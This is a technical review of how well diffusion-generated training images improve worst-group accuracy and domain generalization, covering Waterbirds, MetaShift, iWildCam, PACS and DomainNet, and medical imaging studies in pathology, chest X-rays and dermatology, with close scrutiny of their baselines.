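Luo and colleagues compare SAGE's 89.5% on Waterbirds to ASPIRE's 78.7% with ERM, but only SAGE's score includes refitting the last layer. Without refitting, SAGE scores 77.5% on Waterbirds and 49.8% on CelebA, about one point below ASPIRE on each. ASPIRE used a twentieth as many generated images on Waterbirds and less than a hundredth as many on CelebA. For both methods, adding generated images to ordinary training recovers only a small part of the worst-group accuracy lost to the shortcut.

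ASPIRE raised DFR's worst-group accuracy by 3.6 points on Waterbirds and 5.0 on CelebA. Ghosh and colleagues refitted the last layer on balanced training images instead of validation images, so their baselines should be compared with the 90.2% and 80.7% that Kirichenko and colleagues reported for that variant. The CelebA baseline of 80.5% is close to the reported figure, and the gain there, equivalent to classifying nine more blond men correctly, looks genuine. The Waterbirds baseline of 81.7% is 8.5 points below the reported figure. Even with ASPIRE's images, DFR scored 4.9 points less than Kirichenko and colleagues obtained from real training images alone.

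ASPIRE's largest gain came on Hard ImageNet, a set of 15 classes with several shortcuts each and no training images without them. Ghosh and colleagues doubled the training set with generated images, and ERM's worst-group accuracy rose from 12.6% to 50.1%. As in the experiments at 99.9% bias, generation helped most where there were no rare examples to reweight. Ghosh and colleagues also report 65.6% for Group DRO without generated images, but this is hard to interpret because the dataset has no group labels for Group DRO to use.

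## Test domains absent from training: MetaShift and the domain-shift suites

Reweighting needs at least a few training examples of every group, but the test images in MetaShift and the larger domain-shift suites show contexts or visual styles that never occur in training. Generated images raised average accuracy on these suites by about 2 to 22 points over ERM. However, the prompts usually named the test domain, and on two of four suites, real images from the web worked about as well as generated ones or better.

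### Rare groups and missing domains

A rare group has few training images and a missing domain has none. Suppose that n(y, a) training images show class y in context a, and that training gives each of them the weight w(y, a). Together they make up this share of the weighted training set:

$$p_w(y,a)=\frac{w(y,a)\,n(y,a)}{\sum_{y',a'}w(y',a')\,n(y',a')}.$$

On Waterbirds, a large weight can give waterbirds on land the same share of the weighted training data as any other group. In MetaShift's training set, however, cats appear only with beds and sofas, and dogs only with benches and bikes. There are no cats with benches, so that group's share is zero whatever its weight. Every sofa appears with a cat, so p_w(cat | sofa) is 1 under any weights, and a network that used only the furniture and bikes could classify the whole training set correctly. Group DRO has the same limit because it only chooses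 weights.

MetaShift's training set therefore lacks pictures of cats on benches and dogs on beds, which would break the link between context and class, and pictures of animals on shelves, which would show the test context. Generators can make either kind, but neither of the two methods with the best MetaShift scores targets shelves. Yadav and colleagues used prompts that mention a bed, a sofa, a bench and a bicycle. They describe repainting each photograph with the contexts of the opposite class, which would put cats on benches. This would allow only two generated pictures per photograph, but their final set has 2,880 for 1,123 photographs, so some probably show the animal in its usual kind of context.

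SAGE does not even cross the contexts. Each of its invented words belongs to one class, so its new cat images are based on clusters of training cat images, and nothing steers the generator towards a cat on a bench. Its gain on MetaShift must have another source, perhaps more varied pictures of the animals. That explanation is uncertain, because pictures from Stable Diffusion without fine-tuning should be at least as varied and added only 1.4 points.

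### Shelf photographs in the validation set

DFR avoids the limit on reweighting by using images from outside the training set. No MetaShift training image shows a shelf, but all 81 validation images do, and DFR fits its last layer to a balanced set of 68 of them. This adapts the network to the test domain, whereas on Waterbirds DFR rebalances contexts already present in the training data. On MetaShift, DFR is therefore closer to a baseline with added real data than to reweighting.

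Luo and colleagues ran tests with different numbers of images, which show how much those photographs help. All the rows below use their simplified version of DFR and features from a network trained on real images.

| Images for the last layer | Number | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| none (ERM) | 0 | 64.2 |
| real, all with shelves | 68 | 69.5 |
| generated | 44 | 62.6 |
| generated | 88 | 68.5 |
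| generated | 132 | 73.4 |

Linear interpolation between the two smaller generated sets gives an accuracy of about 66% for 68 images, roughly 4 points below the real photographs. The gap is about one standard error on this small test set, but it suggests that the generated set did better because it was larger, not because each image was more useful. More real shelf photographs might have done as well, though someone would have had to collect and label them.

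The shelf photographs also affect model selection. Yadav and colleagues report that Group DRO scored almost 6 points above ERM, which is surprising because Group DRO can only reweight the training images of sofas and benches. According to their table, Group DRO used the validation labels and ERM did not, so some of the gap may come from choosing settings on shelf images. The fairest MetaShift comparison is the one in which SAGE's images added 7.9 points, because both sides refitted the last layer on the same 68 photographs.

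### Ordinary training as the standard

Research on domain generalization usually applies a stricter rule. Researchers train on all but one of a dataset's domains, such as photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, and test on the one left out. *Harmonizing and Merging Source Models for CLIP-based Domain Generalization* (2025) describes the usual protocol, which holds out 20% of the training domains' images for model selection, so the test domain influences neither the weights nor the settings.

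This protocol comes from DomainBed, a test suite with seven datasets and nine baseline algorithms. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz introduced it in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) because papers differed in their networks, datasets and selection rules. They argued that an algorithm without a rule for model selection is incomplete, and they found that carefully implemented ERM matched the state of the art on every dataset. To show a gain, a generative method should therefore beat tuned ERM.

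The specialized algorithms added little on PACS, which has 9,991 images of seven kinds of object in the four styles above. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) lists ERM at 85.5%, and *DGFamba* (2025) lists Group DRO at 84.4% and three other algorithms at 84.6% to 85.2%. Group DRO's groups in DomainBed are the training domains, so it can shift weight between paintings and cartoons but cannot supply sketches when those are held out for testing.

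Most scores on these suites are averages over test domains, which can hide a low score on one of them. Group DRO's average of 84.4%, for example, includes 96.7% on photographs and 78.3% on sketches. WILDS, a collection of datasets with shifts from real applications, uses different measures for different datasets. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) reports worst-group accuracy on FMoW (satellite images) and macro F1 on iWildCam (wildlife photographs). F1 combines a class's precision with the share of its images that the network finds, and macro F1 averages it over classes, so a rare species counts as much as a common one.

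### ALIA at two camera-trap locations

Ecologists take the iWildCam photographs with fixed, motion-activated cameras. The version in *WILDS* (2020) has 182 species and over 200 training cameras, and its test photographs come from other cameras, where the vegetation, light and animals are different.

Dunlap, Umino and colleagues (2023), in *Diversify Your Vision Datasets with Automatic Diffusion-Based Augmentation*, tested a generative method, ALIA, on a smaller version with seven classes and two test locations. ALIA works in four steps:

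1. A captioning model describes the photographs.
2. GPT-4 summarizes 200 of the captions into fewer than ten descriptions of settings, such as "in a forest in the dark".
3. Stable Diffusion edits the training photographs to match each description.
4. Two filters remove failed edits. One uses CLIP to discard pictures that no longer show the right kind of subject. The other discards a picture if a classifier trained on the original data is very confident about it, because the edit has then either changed too little or turned the animal into another species.

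For iWildCam, the descriptions came from animal-free photographs taken at the two test locations, so the prompts described the test domain even though the training set contained no photographs from those locations. The table gives average accuracy for a ResNet-50.

| Change to the 6,052 training photographs | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| none | 67.5 |
| RandAugment (random distortions and colour changes) | 73.0 |
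| 2,224 real photographs from other cameras | 74.1 |
| pictures generated from text alone | 75.6 |
| CutMix (patches of one photograph pasted into another) | 77.6 |
| ALIA | 84.9 |

ALIA beat plain ERM by 17.4 points and CutMix, which needs no generator, by 7.3. It also beat training with added real photographs by 10.8 points, but that comparison favours ALIA because its prompts described both test locations, while the real photographs came from neither. Dunlap and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain part of the difference. CutMix also beat the real photographs, so they were not a very demanding control.

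Editing the photographs at all seems to have mattered more than knowing the test locations. Edits made with one general prompt, "a camera trap photo" of the animal "in the wild", scored 79.9%. Prompts based on the test locations raised this to 82.6%, and filtering raised it to 84.9%. The 2.7-point gain from the location prompts is within the variation between runs, as the standard deviation with the general prompt was 4.2 points. The choice of editing tool had a larger effect. InstructPix2Pix, which follows written editing instructions, often erased detail or made the photographs look airbrushed, and ALIA scored 76.2% with it, below CutMix.

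The mix of species is a further problem:

| Share of photographs | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| no animal | 37% | 71% | 1% |
| impala | 16% | 5% | 54% |
| elephant | 6% | 2% | 24% |
| cattle | 13% | 7% | 17% |
| zebra, giraffe and dik-dik | 28% | 15% | 5% |

A network that always answered "impala" would score 54%. Dunlap and colleagues chose the learning rate and L2 penalty by validation accuracy, which mostly measures how well a network recognizes an empty scene. They searched 20 combinations for the ERM baseline and used the best for every method, so the baseline was tuned at least as much as ALIA. Their published code supports class weights in the loss, which should offset some of the skew towards empty photographs. They did not compare ALIA with Group DRO. Macro F1 would have been more informative than accuracy because it would give the 47 giraffes, which make up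 0.6% of the test set, a seventh of the weight.

*Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* (2023) uses a broader set of baselines for iWildCam. It compares generator-free augmentations designed for a particular shift with four general augmentations and several methods that train for features shared across domains. *Controlled Training Data Generation with Diffusion Models* (2024) builds on ALIA by refining the prompts with feedback from the classifier and the generated images. It reports higher accuracy than ALIA with fewer images.

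Dunlap and colleagues announced on the project's code page that a bug in saving checkpoints had affected their ALIA experiments, and that ordinary augmentation beat ALIA on a bird-species dataset when they reran the experiments. The iWildCam figures above come from the revised paper of October 2023.

The revised paper also tests missing combinations on Waterbirds. The training set had 874 landbirds on land, 265 waterbirds on water and no images of the rare groups. ALIA reached 71.4% accuracy averaged over the two classes, about 7 points more than the other augmentations. A classifier that used only the background would score 50%. Roder and Schweighofer's background swapping reached 92.2% on the worst group after they removed both rare groups, but they had about four times as many training images.

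### From one domain to many

In *Not Just Pretty Pictures*, Yuan, Pinto and colleagues (2022) ran a much larger test. They trained on one domain at a time and tested on all the others, which is harder than DomainBed's usual task. Besides PACS, they used OfficeHome (65 kinds of everyday object), the full NICO++ (objects in six natural contexts) and DomainNet (345 classes in six styles). For each training image, Stable Diffusion 1.5 made one picture per test domain, which meant three pictures on PACS and OfficeHome and five on NICO++ and DomainNet. The simplest prompts named the domain and the class, as in "a sketch of an elephant".

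They compared two main ways of making the pictures. SDEdit adds noise to a training image and removes it under the new prompt, so the result keeps some of the original layout. The other generates pictures from text alone. They also searched Stable Diffusion's training data with the same prompts and added the real pictures they found. The table gives a ResNet-50's average accuracy over all pairs of training and test domains. Its second row gives the best result from ten other augmentation methods for each dataset.

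| Images added | PACS | OfficeHome | NICO++ | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (ERM) | 62.0 | 61.9 | 70.0 | 25.3 |
| best other augmentation | 68.9 | 63.0 | 70.6 | 26.5 |
| edited with SDEdit | 76.4 | 64.7 | 71.1 | 31.9 |
| generated from text | 83.7 | 67.6 | 71.5 | 40.8 |
| real pictures from the web | 82.9 | 70.1 | 70.4 | 31.1 |

The gains are large for domains that are artistic styles and small for natural settings. NICO++ is the closest of the four to MetaShift, since it tests animals and objects in autumn scenes, dim light, grass or water. Generating images from text added less than 2 points on NICO++. Longer prompts from a language model raised the SDEdit result to 73.7%, for a gain of 3.7 points. A ResNet-50 pretrained on photographs apparently generalizes fairly well to new scenery but not to sketches.

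One training domain accounts for almost half of the DomainNet gain. After training only on Quick, Draw! doodles, ERM averaged 6.9% accuracy on the other five domains, and adding generated pictures raised this to 48.4%. Because accuracy was so low with doodles alone, most of what the network learned in this case must have come from the generator. The average gain over the other five training domains was 10.3 points.

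Yuan and colleagues used published settings for the other augmentations and did not include Group DRO. With a single training domain, DomainBed's version of Group DRO would have only one group and be equivalent to ERM.

DomainBed's ERM scores are a useful standard for three of the suites. The last column gives results for ERM trained on real images from every domain except the test domain.

| Dataset | One real domain | One real domain plus generated pictures | All other real domains |
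|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 62.0 | 83.7 | 85.5 |
| OfficeHome | 61.9 | 67.6 | 66.5 |
| DomainNet | 25.3 | 40.8 | 40.9 |

With generated pictures, a network trained on one real domain scored at most 2 points below one trained on three to five, and sometimes slightly above it. This is useful for someone who has only photographs. But the generated sets included pictures in the style of the test domain, which DomainBed's ERM was not trained on, so equal scores do not mean that generated images are as good as real ones.

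Adding edited pictures helps less when the training data already covers several real domains. Yuan and colleagues also trained on three PACS domains and tested on the fourth. ERM averaged 81.6%, and adding edited pictures raised this to 86.9%. Their ERM baseline is 3.9 points below DomainBed's, so if they used the same ResNet-50, the gain over well-tuned ERM may be closer to 1.4 points than 5.3. On photographs, ERM already reached 96.3%, and adding edited pictures lowered accuracy by half a point.

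### Prompts that name the test domain

A prompt such as "a sketch of an elephant" uses knowledge of the test domain. To measure how much this helps, Yuan and colleagues repeated the SDEdit experiments without pictures of the test domain. Average accuracy fell only from 76.4% to 76.0% on PACS and from 71.1% to 70.9% on NICO++. They conclude that an exact description of the test domain is unnecessary.

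The PACS result is less clear when broken down by training domain:

| Training domain | Test domain in the prompts | Test domain left out | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| art | 82.7 | 81.2 | −1.5 |
| photographs | 62.9 | 57.5 | −5.4 |
| cartoons | 86.3 | 84.8 | −1.6 |
| sketches | 73.8 | 80.6 | +6.8 |

Leaving out the test domain lowered accuracy for three of the four training domains, by 2.8 points on average. The overall average hardly changed because accuracy rose by 6.8 points for networks trained on sketches. There is no obvious reason why removing pictures of the test domain should help, so the rise may be due to chance in generation or training. The loss was largest for networks trained on photographs, which are what most people have to train on. For these networks, the edited pictures still added 8.8 points over ERM without the test domain, slightly less than the gain from L2D, a method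 that trains its own small image generator to vary the training pictures. The check covered only SDEdit, not generation from text, which gave the largest gains. Those gains may depend more on the name of the domain.

Simpler augmentations can handle some shifts without a generator. On CIFAR-10-C, a set of small photographs with added blur, noise and other distortions, SDEdit did worse than augmentations that apply such distortions directly.

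### Real pictures from the generator's training data

Using web pictures in place of generated ones tests how much of the gain comes from outside data. On PACS, web pictures gave 96% of the improvement from text-based generation, and on OfficeHome they did 2.5 points better than generated pictures. Stable Diffusion's training data evidently contain many sketched elephants and clip-art chairs that a search engine can find. On DomainNet, which has 345 classes, generated pictures did 9.7 points better. Yuan and colleagues point out that a generator can combine concepts that rarely occur together, which also matters for pictures such as a cat on a bench. The generator also takes up only about 8 gigabytes, compared with more than 200 terabytes for the searchable collection.

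The MetaShift experiments lack this control, which would take little effort to run. Photographs of cats and dogs on shelves, benches and beds are easy to find online, and a few hundred might work as well as the generated pictures. The table shows which controls each experiment has.

| Experiment | Accuracy measured | Test domain in the prompts | ERM baseline | Standard augmentation | Group DRO | Added real images |
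|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALIA on iWildCam | average | yes, from empty photographs | tuned | yes | no | from other cameras |
| SDEdit and text-to-image on four suites | average | yes, except in one check | fixed settings | yes | no | from the web |
| Background repainting on MetaShift | worst-group | no | quoted score | mixing of images only | yes | DFR's shelf images |
| SAGE on MetaShift | worst-group | no | fixed settings | no | no | DFR's shelf images |

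### Results from 2026

Newer work on the larger suites mostly keeps the same design. *Diffusion-Based Data Augmentation for Image Recognition* (2026) tested several diffusion methods on DomainNet, with 20 training photographs per class (6,900 in total) and prompts that named each test domain. The generated pictures improved accuracy on new photographs as well as on the other styles. With so few real images, some of the benefit probably came from having more pictures of each class rather than from the change of style. The gain on Quick, Draw! doodles was limited, and the paper suggests that such simple line drawings are too different from what the generator can produce.

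The paper describes the target data as completely unseen. The classifier's real training images did not include the target styles, but the generator had learned those styles from its own training data, and the prompts named them. *Adversarial Domain Prompt Tuning and Generation for Single Domain Generalization* (2026) also trains on one domain and tests on the rest. It repeats every experiment five times, which reduces the effect of chance, but it too reports average accuracy.

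The 2026 work on sparse autoencoders fine-tunes CLIP without generating images, so its broad outside data comes from pretraining. Among the fine-tuning methods it compared, its own had the highest macro F1 on new iWildCam cameras and the highest worst-group accuracy on the FMoW test set. ALIA's classifier was pretrained on ImageNet, so the gain from ALIA's images might be smaller for a network pretrained on as wide a range of images as Stable Diffusion was. Fine-tuning CLIP on iWildCam with and without those images would test this.

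## Synthetic pathology, chest X-ray and skin images: the Google DeepMind study

Developers of medical classifiers often have few training images of some patient groups, and hospitals then use the classifiers on images unlike the training data. Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024), in *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, used generated images to address both problems in pathology, chest radiology and dermatology. On images from a hospital absent from the training data, their pathology classifier was 48.5% more accurate, in relative terms, than plain ERM, but only 3.2% more accurate than ERM with random colour changes. They did not test Group DRO or last-layer retraining for any of the three tasks, so the study offers only indirect evidence on how generation compares with those methods.

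### Even sampling over hospitals and patients

The researchers, at Google DeepMind and Google Research, trained their own diffusion models on medical images instead of adapting Stable Diffusion. Each model learns to generate an image x from a diagnosis y and, optionally, an attribute a such as the hospital or the patient's sex. They then draw diagnoses in their usual proportions but attribute values evenly, and train the classifier to minimize

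$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big]+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p(y),\;a\sim\text{uniform},\;x\sim\hat p(x\mid y,a)}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big],$$

where α is the share of real images and p̂ is the generator. If nine in ten patients with some condition were women, half of the generated images of that condition would still show men.

| | Pathology | Chest X-rays | Skin photographs |
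|---|---|---|---|
| Task | tumour or no tumour | five conditions | 27 conditions |
| Labelled training images | 302,436 | 201,055 | 9,087 in the more skewed version |
| Test images, same source | 33,560 | 13,332 | 1,349 |
| Test images, new source | 85,054 | 17,723 | 6,639 |
| Attribute given to the generator | hospital | none | sex, age or skin tone |
| Generated share of the classifier's training images | 50% | 100% | 75% |
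| Main measure | accuracy | average AUROC | sensitivity to high-risk conditions |

The baselines differ by task. The two pathology baselines are ERM with and without colour augmentation. For X-rays, the main baseline is a network pretrained on JFT, Google's private image collection. The others use ImageNet-21K for pretraining, random distortions (RandAugment, alone or with standard augmentations), or focal loss, which puts less weight on images the network already classifies confidently. For skin photographs, the researchers added oversampling of rare patient groups.

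The researchers tuned the training settings on the baseline and kept them for every other method, which favours the baseline, although they also used validation data to choose the share of generated images. They trained every classifier with ERM, arguing that no other method consistently beats it under distribution shift. That argument is reasonable when a hospital is missing from the training data, but it is weaker for the skin data, where some patient groups are rare rather than absent, because Group DRO and DFR address that problem.

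### Colour changes and the unseen hospital

The pathology data come from Camelyon17, a set of small patches cut from microscope slides of lymph nodes, and the classifier must identify which patches contain breast cancer. The slides come from five hospitals, with three used for training, one for model selection and one for testing. Pathologists stain the tissue with two dyes, hematoxylin and eosin, and the resulting shades differ between hospitals. Colour augmentation directly addresses this variation by randomly changing the brightness, contrast, saturation and hue of the training patches.

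Google DeepMind's code release for the study, *augmentations_medical_images*, lists absolute scores for one trained model per setting. Its generative models also use colour augmentation. In the skewed setting, two of the three training hospitals contribute only about 100 labelled patches.

| Labelled data | Method | Accuracy, training hospitals | Gap between them | Accuracy, unseen hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
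| all | ERM | 92.4 | 4.1 | 62.4 |
| all | generated images | 98.0 | 0.6 | 94.8 |
| skewed | ERM | 75.7 | 46.4 | 64.3 |
| skewed | generated images | 96.0 | 2.3 | 94.2 |

The release has no model trained with colour augmentation alone, but the relative gains allow an estimate of its accuracy. If 94.8% is close to the average over the study's five runs, gains of 48.5% over plain ERM and 3.2% over ERM with colour augmentation imply accuracies of about 63.8% and 91.9% for those two baselines. Colour augmentation would then account for about 28 of the 31 points gained, and the generated images for the other 3.

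The larger gain also depends on a baseline whose accuracy varies widely. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) describes Camelyon17 models that all score 95% on the training hospitals but between about 50% and 95% on the unseen one. Because of this variation, *WILDS* specifies ten runs per method on this dataset, compared with three on others. In the code release, ERM did slightly better on the unseen hospital when trained on nearly 249,000 fewer labelled patches.

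The same instability appears in an earlier version of the study, a preprint that Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2023) posted under the same title. In it, the gain over the baseline on the test hospital is 7.7 percentage points. That would be a relative gain of 48.5% only if the baseline had scored 15.9%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. The two versions must therefore be based on different results.

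Other teams have reached similar accuracy on this hospital's images without a generator. *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* uses "stain jitter", which varies the colours along the axes of the two dyes, and also applies it while fine-tuning CLIP. *Physics-Grounded Adversarial Stain Augmentation with Calibrated Coverage Guarantees* (Hong, 2026) searches for the stain change that most increases the network's loss and trains on the result, using measurements on 1,000 training images to limit the search to realistic changes. *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (2021) covers two methods that learn from unlabelled patches. SwAV uses the patches to pretrain the network, while Noisy Student has a trained network label them and trains another network on those labels.

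| Method | Unlabelled patches from the test hospital | Accuracy, unseen hospital |
|---|---|---|
| ERM without augmentation, two teams | no | 63.9 and 70.8 |
| ERM with general augmentation | no | 82.0 |
| Noisy Student | yes | 86.7 |
| Stain jitter | no | 90.5 |
| SwAV | yes | 91.4 |
| Adversarial stain changes | no | 93.9 |
| Generated images and colour augmentation, one model | no | 94.8 |
| CLIP, fine-tuned | no | 96.0 |
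| CLIP, fine-tuned with stain jitter | no | 97.1 |

Hong's method comes within a point of the generative model, a gap smaller than the method's standard deviation of 1.6 points. Fine-tuned CLIP does better than both, even without colour changes. These teams used different networks, and Hong averages accuracy over slides, so small differences in the table mean little. Still, nothing in the table suggests that this task needs a generative model.

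Leaving out Group DRO probably mattered little here. *WILDS* treated each hospital as a group and found Group DRO no better than ERM. As with the cats and dogs on shelves, reweighting can't add what the training data lacks, in this case the stain of a hospital outside the three used for training.

### Images without labels

The generator trained on more data than the classifiers it was compared with. Besides the labelled patches, it used 1.8 million unlabelled ones from the three training hospitals, each with its hospital identifier. The researchers used zeros in place of the missing diagnoses, so the generator could learn what each hospital's slides look like even from patches with no cancer label.

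This matters most in the skewed setting. The ERM baseline had about 100 patches from each of two hospitals, while the generator also had 600,030 unlabelled patches from each. The comparison therefore measures the combined value of the unlabelled patches and the generator.

The baselines could have used the same patches. SwAV, which uses no generator, reached 91.4%, 9.4 points above ERM with the same general augmentation. But access to unlabelled images is not enough by itself. Four of the six methods in that comparison scored below ERM, including one that penalizes features that reveal the hospital. *Prominent Roles of Conditionally Invariant Components in Domain Adaptation* (2023) makes the same distinction between methods, listing ERM and Group DRO among those that use only labelled patches from the training hospitals.

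The pathology generator did beat SwAV by 3.4 points, even though only SwAV trained on unlabelled patches from the test hospital. It would be fairer to train SwAV on the training hospitals' 1.8 million patches, with the same network and colour changes as the generative model.

### A smaller gap and a better worst group

Ktena and colleagues measure fairness by the gap between the best and worst groups' scores, G = b − w. The gap can shrink without any benefit to the worst group. For example, if accuracy falls from 90% to 75% in one group and stays at 70% in the other, the gap narrows from 20 points to 5. The gap can also stay the same when the worst group improves, as it does if both groups gain 6 points.

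With two groups, one can recover the worst score from the average score m and the gap:

$$w=m-(1-s)\,G,$$

where s is the worst group's share of the test cases. With more groups, w is still at least m − G and at most 100 − G. These limits are enough to settle the question for the released pathology models. In the skewed setting, ERM's worst training hospital scored at most 53.6%, since no hospital can exceed 100%. With generated images, the worst hospital scored at least 93.7%. Worst-group accuracy therefore rose by at least 40 points, so the smaller gap did not come from lower accuracy elsewhere.

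With all the labelled data, the same reasoning gives a rise of at least 5 points. The journal article is less clear about how much the gap narrowed, giving 20 points in the text and 30 in the summary table. Without the scores for colour augmentation alone, we can't tell how much of the improvement at the worst-performing hospital required generated images.

The unseen hospital is a single group, so its 94.8% is an average that could hide poor results on particular slides. Hong also reports worst-group accuracy, presumably for the worst slide. The adversarial method scored 93.9% on average and 84.9% on its worst group, compared with 63.9% and 36.1% for ERM. RandStainNA, another stain augmentation, had a higher average than mild stain jitter (85.2% compared with 80.4%) but a lower worst-group accuracy (57.6% compared with 66.1%). The runs varied widely, so that reversal may be due to chance.

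A small gap at the training hospitals also doesn't guarantee a small gap elsewhere. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* reports that removing demographic shortcuts narrowed gaps on data like the training set, but that this fairness did not carry over to data from new sources and that removing the shortcuts worsened other clinical measures.

### Chest X-rays: a smaller sex gap without balancing

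For chest X-rays, the researchers trained on CheXpert and tested on both CheXpert and ChestX-ray14, a collection from the US National Institutes of Health. The five conditions are a collapsed lung area (atelectasis), consolidation, an enlarged heart (cardiomegaly), fluid around the lungs (pleural effusion) and fluid in the lungs (pulmonary oedema). The generator's training data included CheXpert images with uncertain labels, which the baseline classifiers left out, but no unlabelled images and nothing from ChestX-ray14.

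On ChestX-ray14, average AUROC rose by 5.2% in relative terms. The absolute gain is between 2.6 and 4.9 points, because a useful baseline scores at least 50 and AUROC cannot exceed 100. Much of the gain may come from cardiomegaly, for which AUROC rose by 21.1%. If that figure refers to the same test set and the baselines for the five conditions were similar, cardiomegaly accounts for about four-fifths of the average gain. The generated images improved results for atelectasis only marginally.

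The gap between men and women fell by 44.6%, which the summary table gives as 3.1 points, so it must have narrowed from about 7.0 points to 3.9. Overall AUROC is roughly an average of the two sexes' scores, though not exactly, because it also compares men with women. Treating it as an average, the sex with the lower score gained about 4 to 7 points and the other about 1 to 4.

Sampling the sexes evenly cannot explain this result, because the X-ray generator received only the diagnosis, not the patient's sex. The final classifier trained entirely on generated images, which gave the best trade-off between accuracy and fairness. The improvement therefore required no group labels in training, but its cause is unclear. Ktena and colleagues suggest in the preprint that generated images are more typical examples of a condition than real ones, but their evidence comes from skin photographs.

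They also report a 31.7% smaller gap between racial groups on CheXpert. This measure is much noisier because it compares the best and worst of up to 15 recorded categories, the smallest of which has only about 30 patients. Later X-ray work, such as *Diffusion-synthesized Chest X-rays improve fairness and diagnostic performance* (Rehman, Chen and colleagues, 2026), also reports smaller disparities between demographic groups.

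### Skin photographs: rare patients and rare diseases

The skin classifier was trained on cases from patients in Hawaii and California who had sent in photographs for remote diagnosis. The harder of its two outside test sets comes from Australia and consists largely of high-risk conditions. A low score on this set can have many causes because, unlike the ISIC test used for SAGE, it does not reverse known shortcuts.

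To study rare groups, the researchers removed some of the men from the training data. The more skewed version has 8,972 women and 115 men. Adding images generated for a specified diagnosis and sex to this version raised the classifier's sensitivity to high-risk conditions (the share of such cases it identifies) by 27.3% on American patients and 63.5% on Australian patients.

Both percentages are relative to the JFT-pretrained baseline, whose absolute sensitivity the text does not give. If the baseline was 20% in Australia, the gain was 12.7 percentage points, and if it was 50%, the gain was about 32. Since sensitivity can't exceed 100%, the largest possible gain is 39 points in Australia and about 21 points for American patients.

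The sex gap in Australia shrank by a factor of 7.5. The reduction in the summary table is 4.4 points, so if both figures describe the same comparison, the gap fell from about 5.1 points to 0.7. Closing the gap could add at most about 5 points for the worse-off sex. That group must have gained at least 12 points even if its baseline sensitivity was only 20%, so most of its improvement came from better detection in both sexes.

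Much of that improvement may come from balancing diseases rather than patients. According to the preprint's appendix, the researchers left the four most common conditions out of the generated skin images. Generated images make up three-quarters of the training mix, so at least three-quarters of the training images show rarer conditions. Two high-risk cancers, basal cell and squamous cell carcinoma, are scarce in the American data but the most common conditions in the Australian test set. Training a classifier on more examples of these cancers should help it detect more of them, whether the extra examples are generated images or repeated real ones.

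The baselines do not test this explanation. Oversampling balanced the sexes but not the diseases, and slightly improved both sensitivity and the gap. Focal loss gives more weight to difficult images but does not control the disease proportions. The study lacks an ERM baseline that repeats real images until the diseases have the same proportions as in the generative mix. Sensitivity also does not measure false alarms. Top-3 accuracy, which counts a case as correct if the right condition is among the classifier's top three guesses, held steady or improved, but it would not reveal a moderate rise in false alarms for cancer.

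The preprint does include one experiment that combines generated images with reweighting. It multiplies the loss on each real image by

$$w(y,a)=\left(\frac{p_{\text{fair}}(a\mid y)}{p_{\text{train}}(a\mid y)}\right)^{k},$$

where p_fair spreads the attribute evenly within each diagnosis. Setting k = 0 leaves the loss unchanged, and k = 1 balances the attribute completely. With generated images of all conditions, the weights raised top-3 accuracy and narrowed the sex gap on both American and Australian patients. With the four common conditions left out, they still narrowed the gap in most cases but lowered accuracy in Australia, so the researchers did not use them in the main experiments. Leaving out the common conditions generally helped more than the weights did, which supports the view that disease balance was the larger factor.

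The generator also trained on unlabelled photographs from the Australian and Colombian test populations, while the baselines, after general pretraining, trained only on the American cases. Pretraining a baseline on the same unlabelled photographs, or retraining the generator without them, would show how much of the 63.5% comes from access to those photographs. The X-ray result doesn't have this problem, and the pathology generator at least didn't train on images from the test hospital.

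To check image quality, three dermatologists each rated 488 generated photographs. They judged half to be good enough to diagnose, and their first choice matched the intended condition 56% of the time, compared with 54% for other dermatologists on real photographs. The recognizable images therefore seem to show the right diseases. The other half may still have helped the classifier, but the researchers did not test it without those images.

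## Synthetic chest X-rays for under-represented patients

Ktena and colleagues gave their chest X-ray generator only a diagnosis, yet their classifier's performance gap between the sexes narrowed. Two later studies also put the patient's age, sex and race in the prompt. Moroianu, Bluethgen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models*, raised AUROC by an average of 4.5 points on five test sets, with gains for nearly every patient group. Rehman and colleagues reported smaller gaps between groups, but two of their comparison models had better worst-group scores despite larger gaps. Neither study tested reweighting, resampling or Group DRO. Most of the benefit on X-rays seems to come from having more images, not from balancing the patient groups.

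### Eight patients for every report

Moroianu and colleagues' generator, RoentGen-v2, is a version of Stable Diffusion 2.1 fine-tuned on about 67,000 X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, a collection from a Boston hospital. Each training prompt gives the patient's age, race and sex, followed by the radiologist's written summary. To make a balanced set, the researchers combined each summary with two sexes and four racial or ethnic groups, and chose an age within five years of the original. For example, a report of fluid around a White man's lungs also yields a synthetic X-ray of an Asian woman of similar age with the same finding. In the synthetic set, a patient's sex and racial or ethnic group are therefore almost unrelated to the disease.

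Three existing classifiers then check each image, accepting it if they recognize the intended sex and race and estimate the age to within seven years. The researchers retried failed prompts up to three times, and 565,154 of the 623,712 prompts produced an accepted image. If the prompts were split evenly among the four racial groups, 37% of those for Asian patients were discarded, making up 99% of all discarded prompts. Asian patients were already the smallest group, with 2,452 real training images.

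The filter does not check whether a generated image shows the disease in its label. A separate classifier had an average AUROC of 81 across five conditions on generated images, compared with 88 on real ones, so some of the synthetic disease labels are probably wrong.

### Overall accuracy on five test sets

The researchers trained a DenseNet-121 in four ways. The table gives AUROC as a percentage, averaged over eight labels, with 95% intervals for the main comparison.

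| Test set | Images | Real only | Synthetic only | Mixed | Synthetic, then real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR, Boston | 7,584 | 77.2 (76.5–78.1) | 75.6 | 77.0 | 79.8 (79.1–80.6) |
| CheXpert, Stanford | 20,531 | 70.0 (69.6–70.5) | 71.5 | 73.0 | 73.2 (72.8–73.6) |
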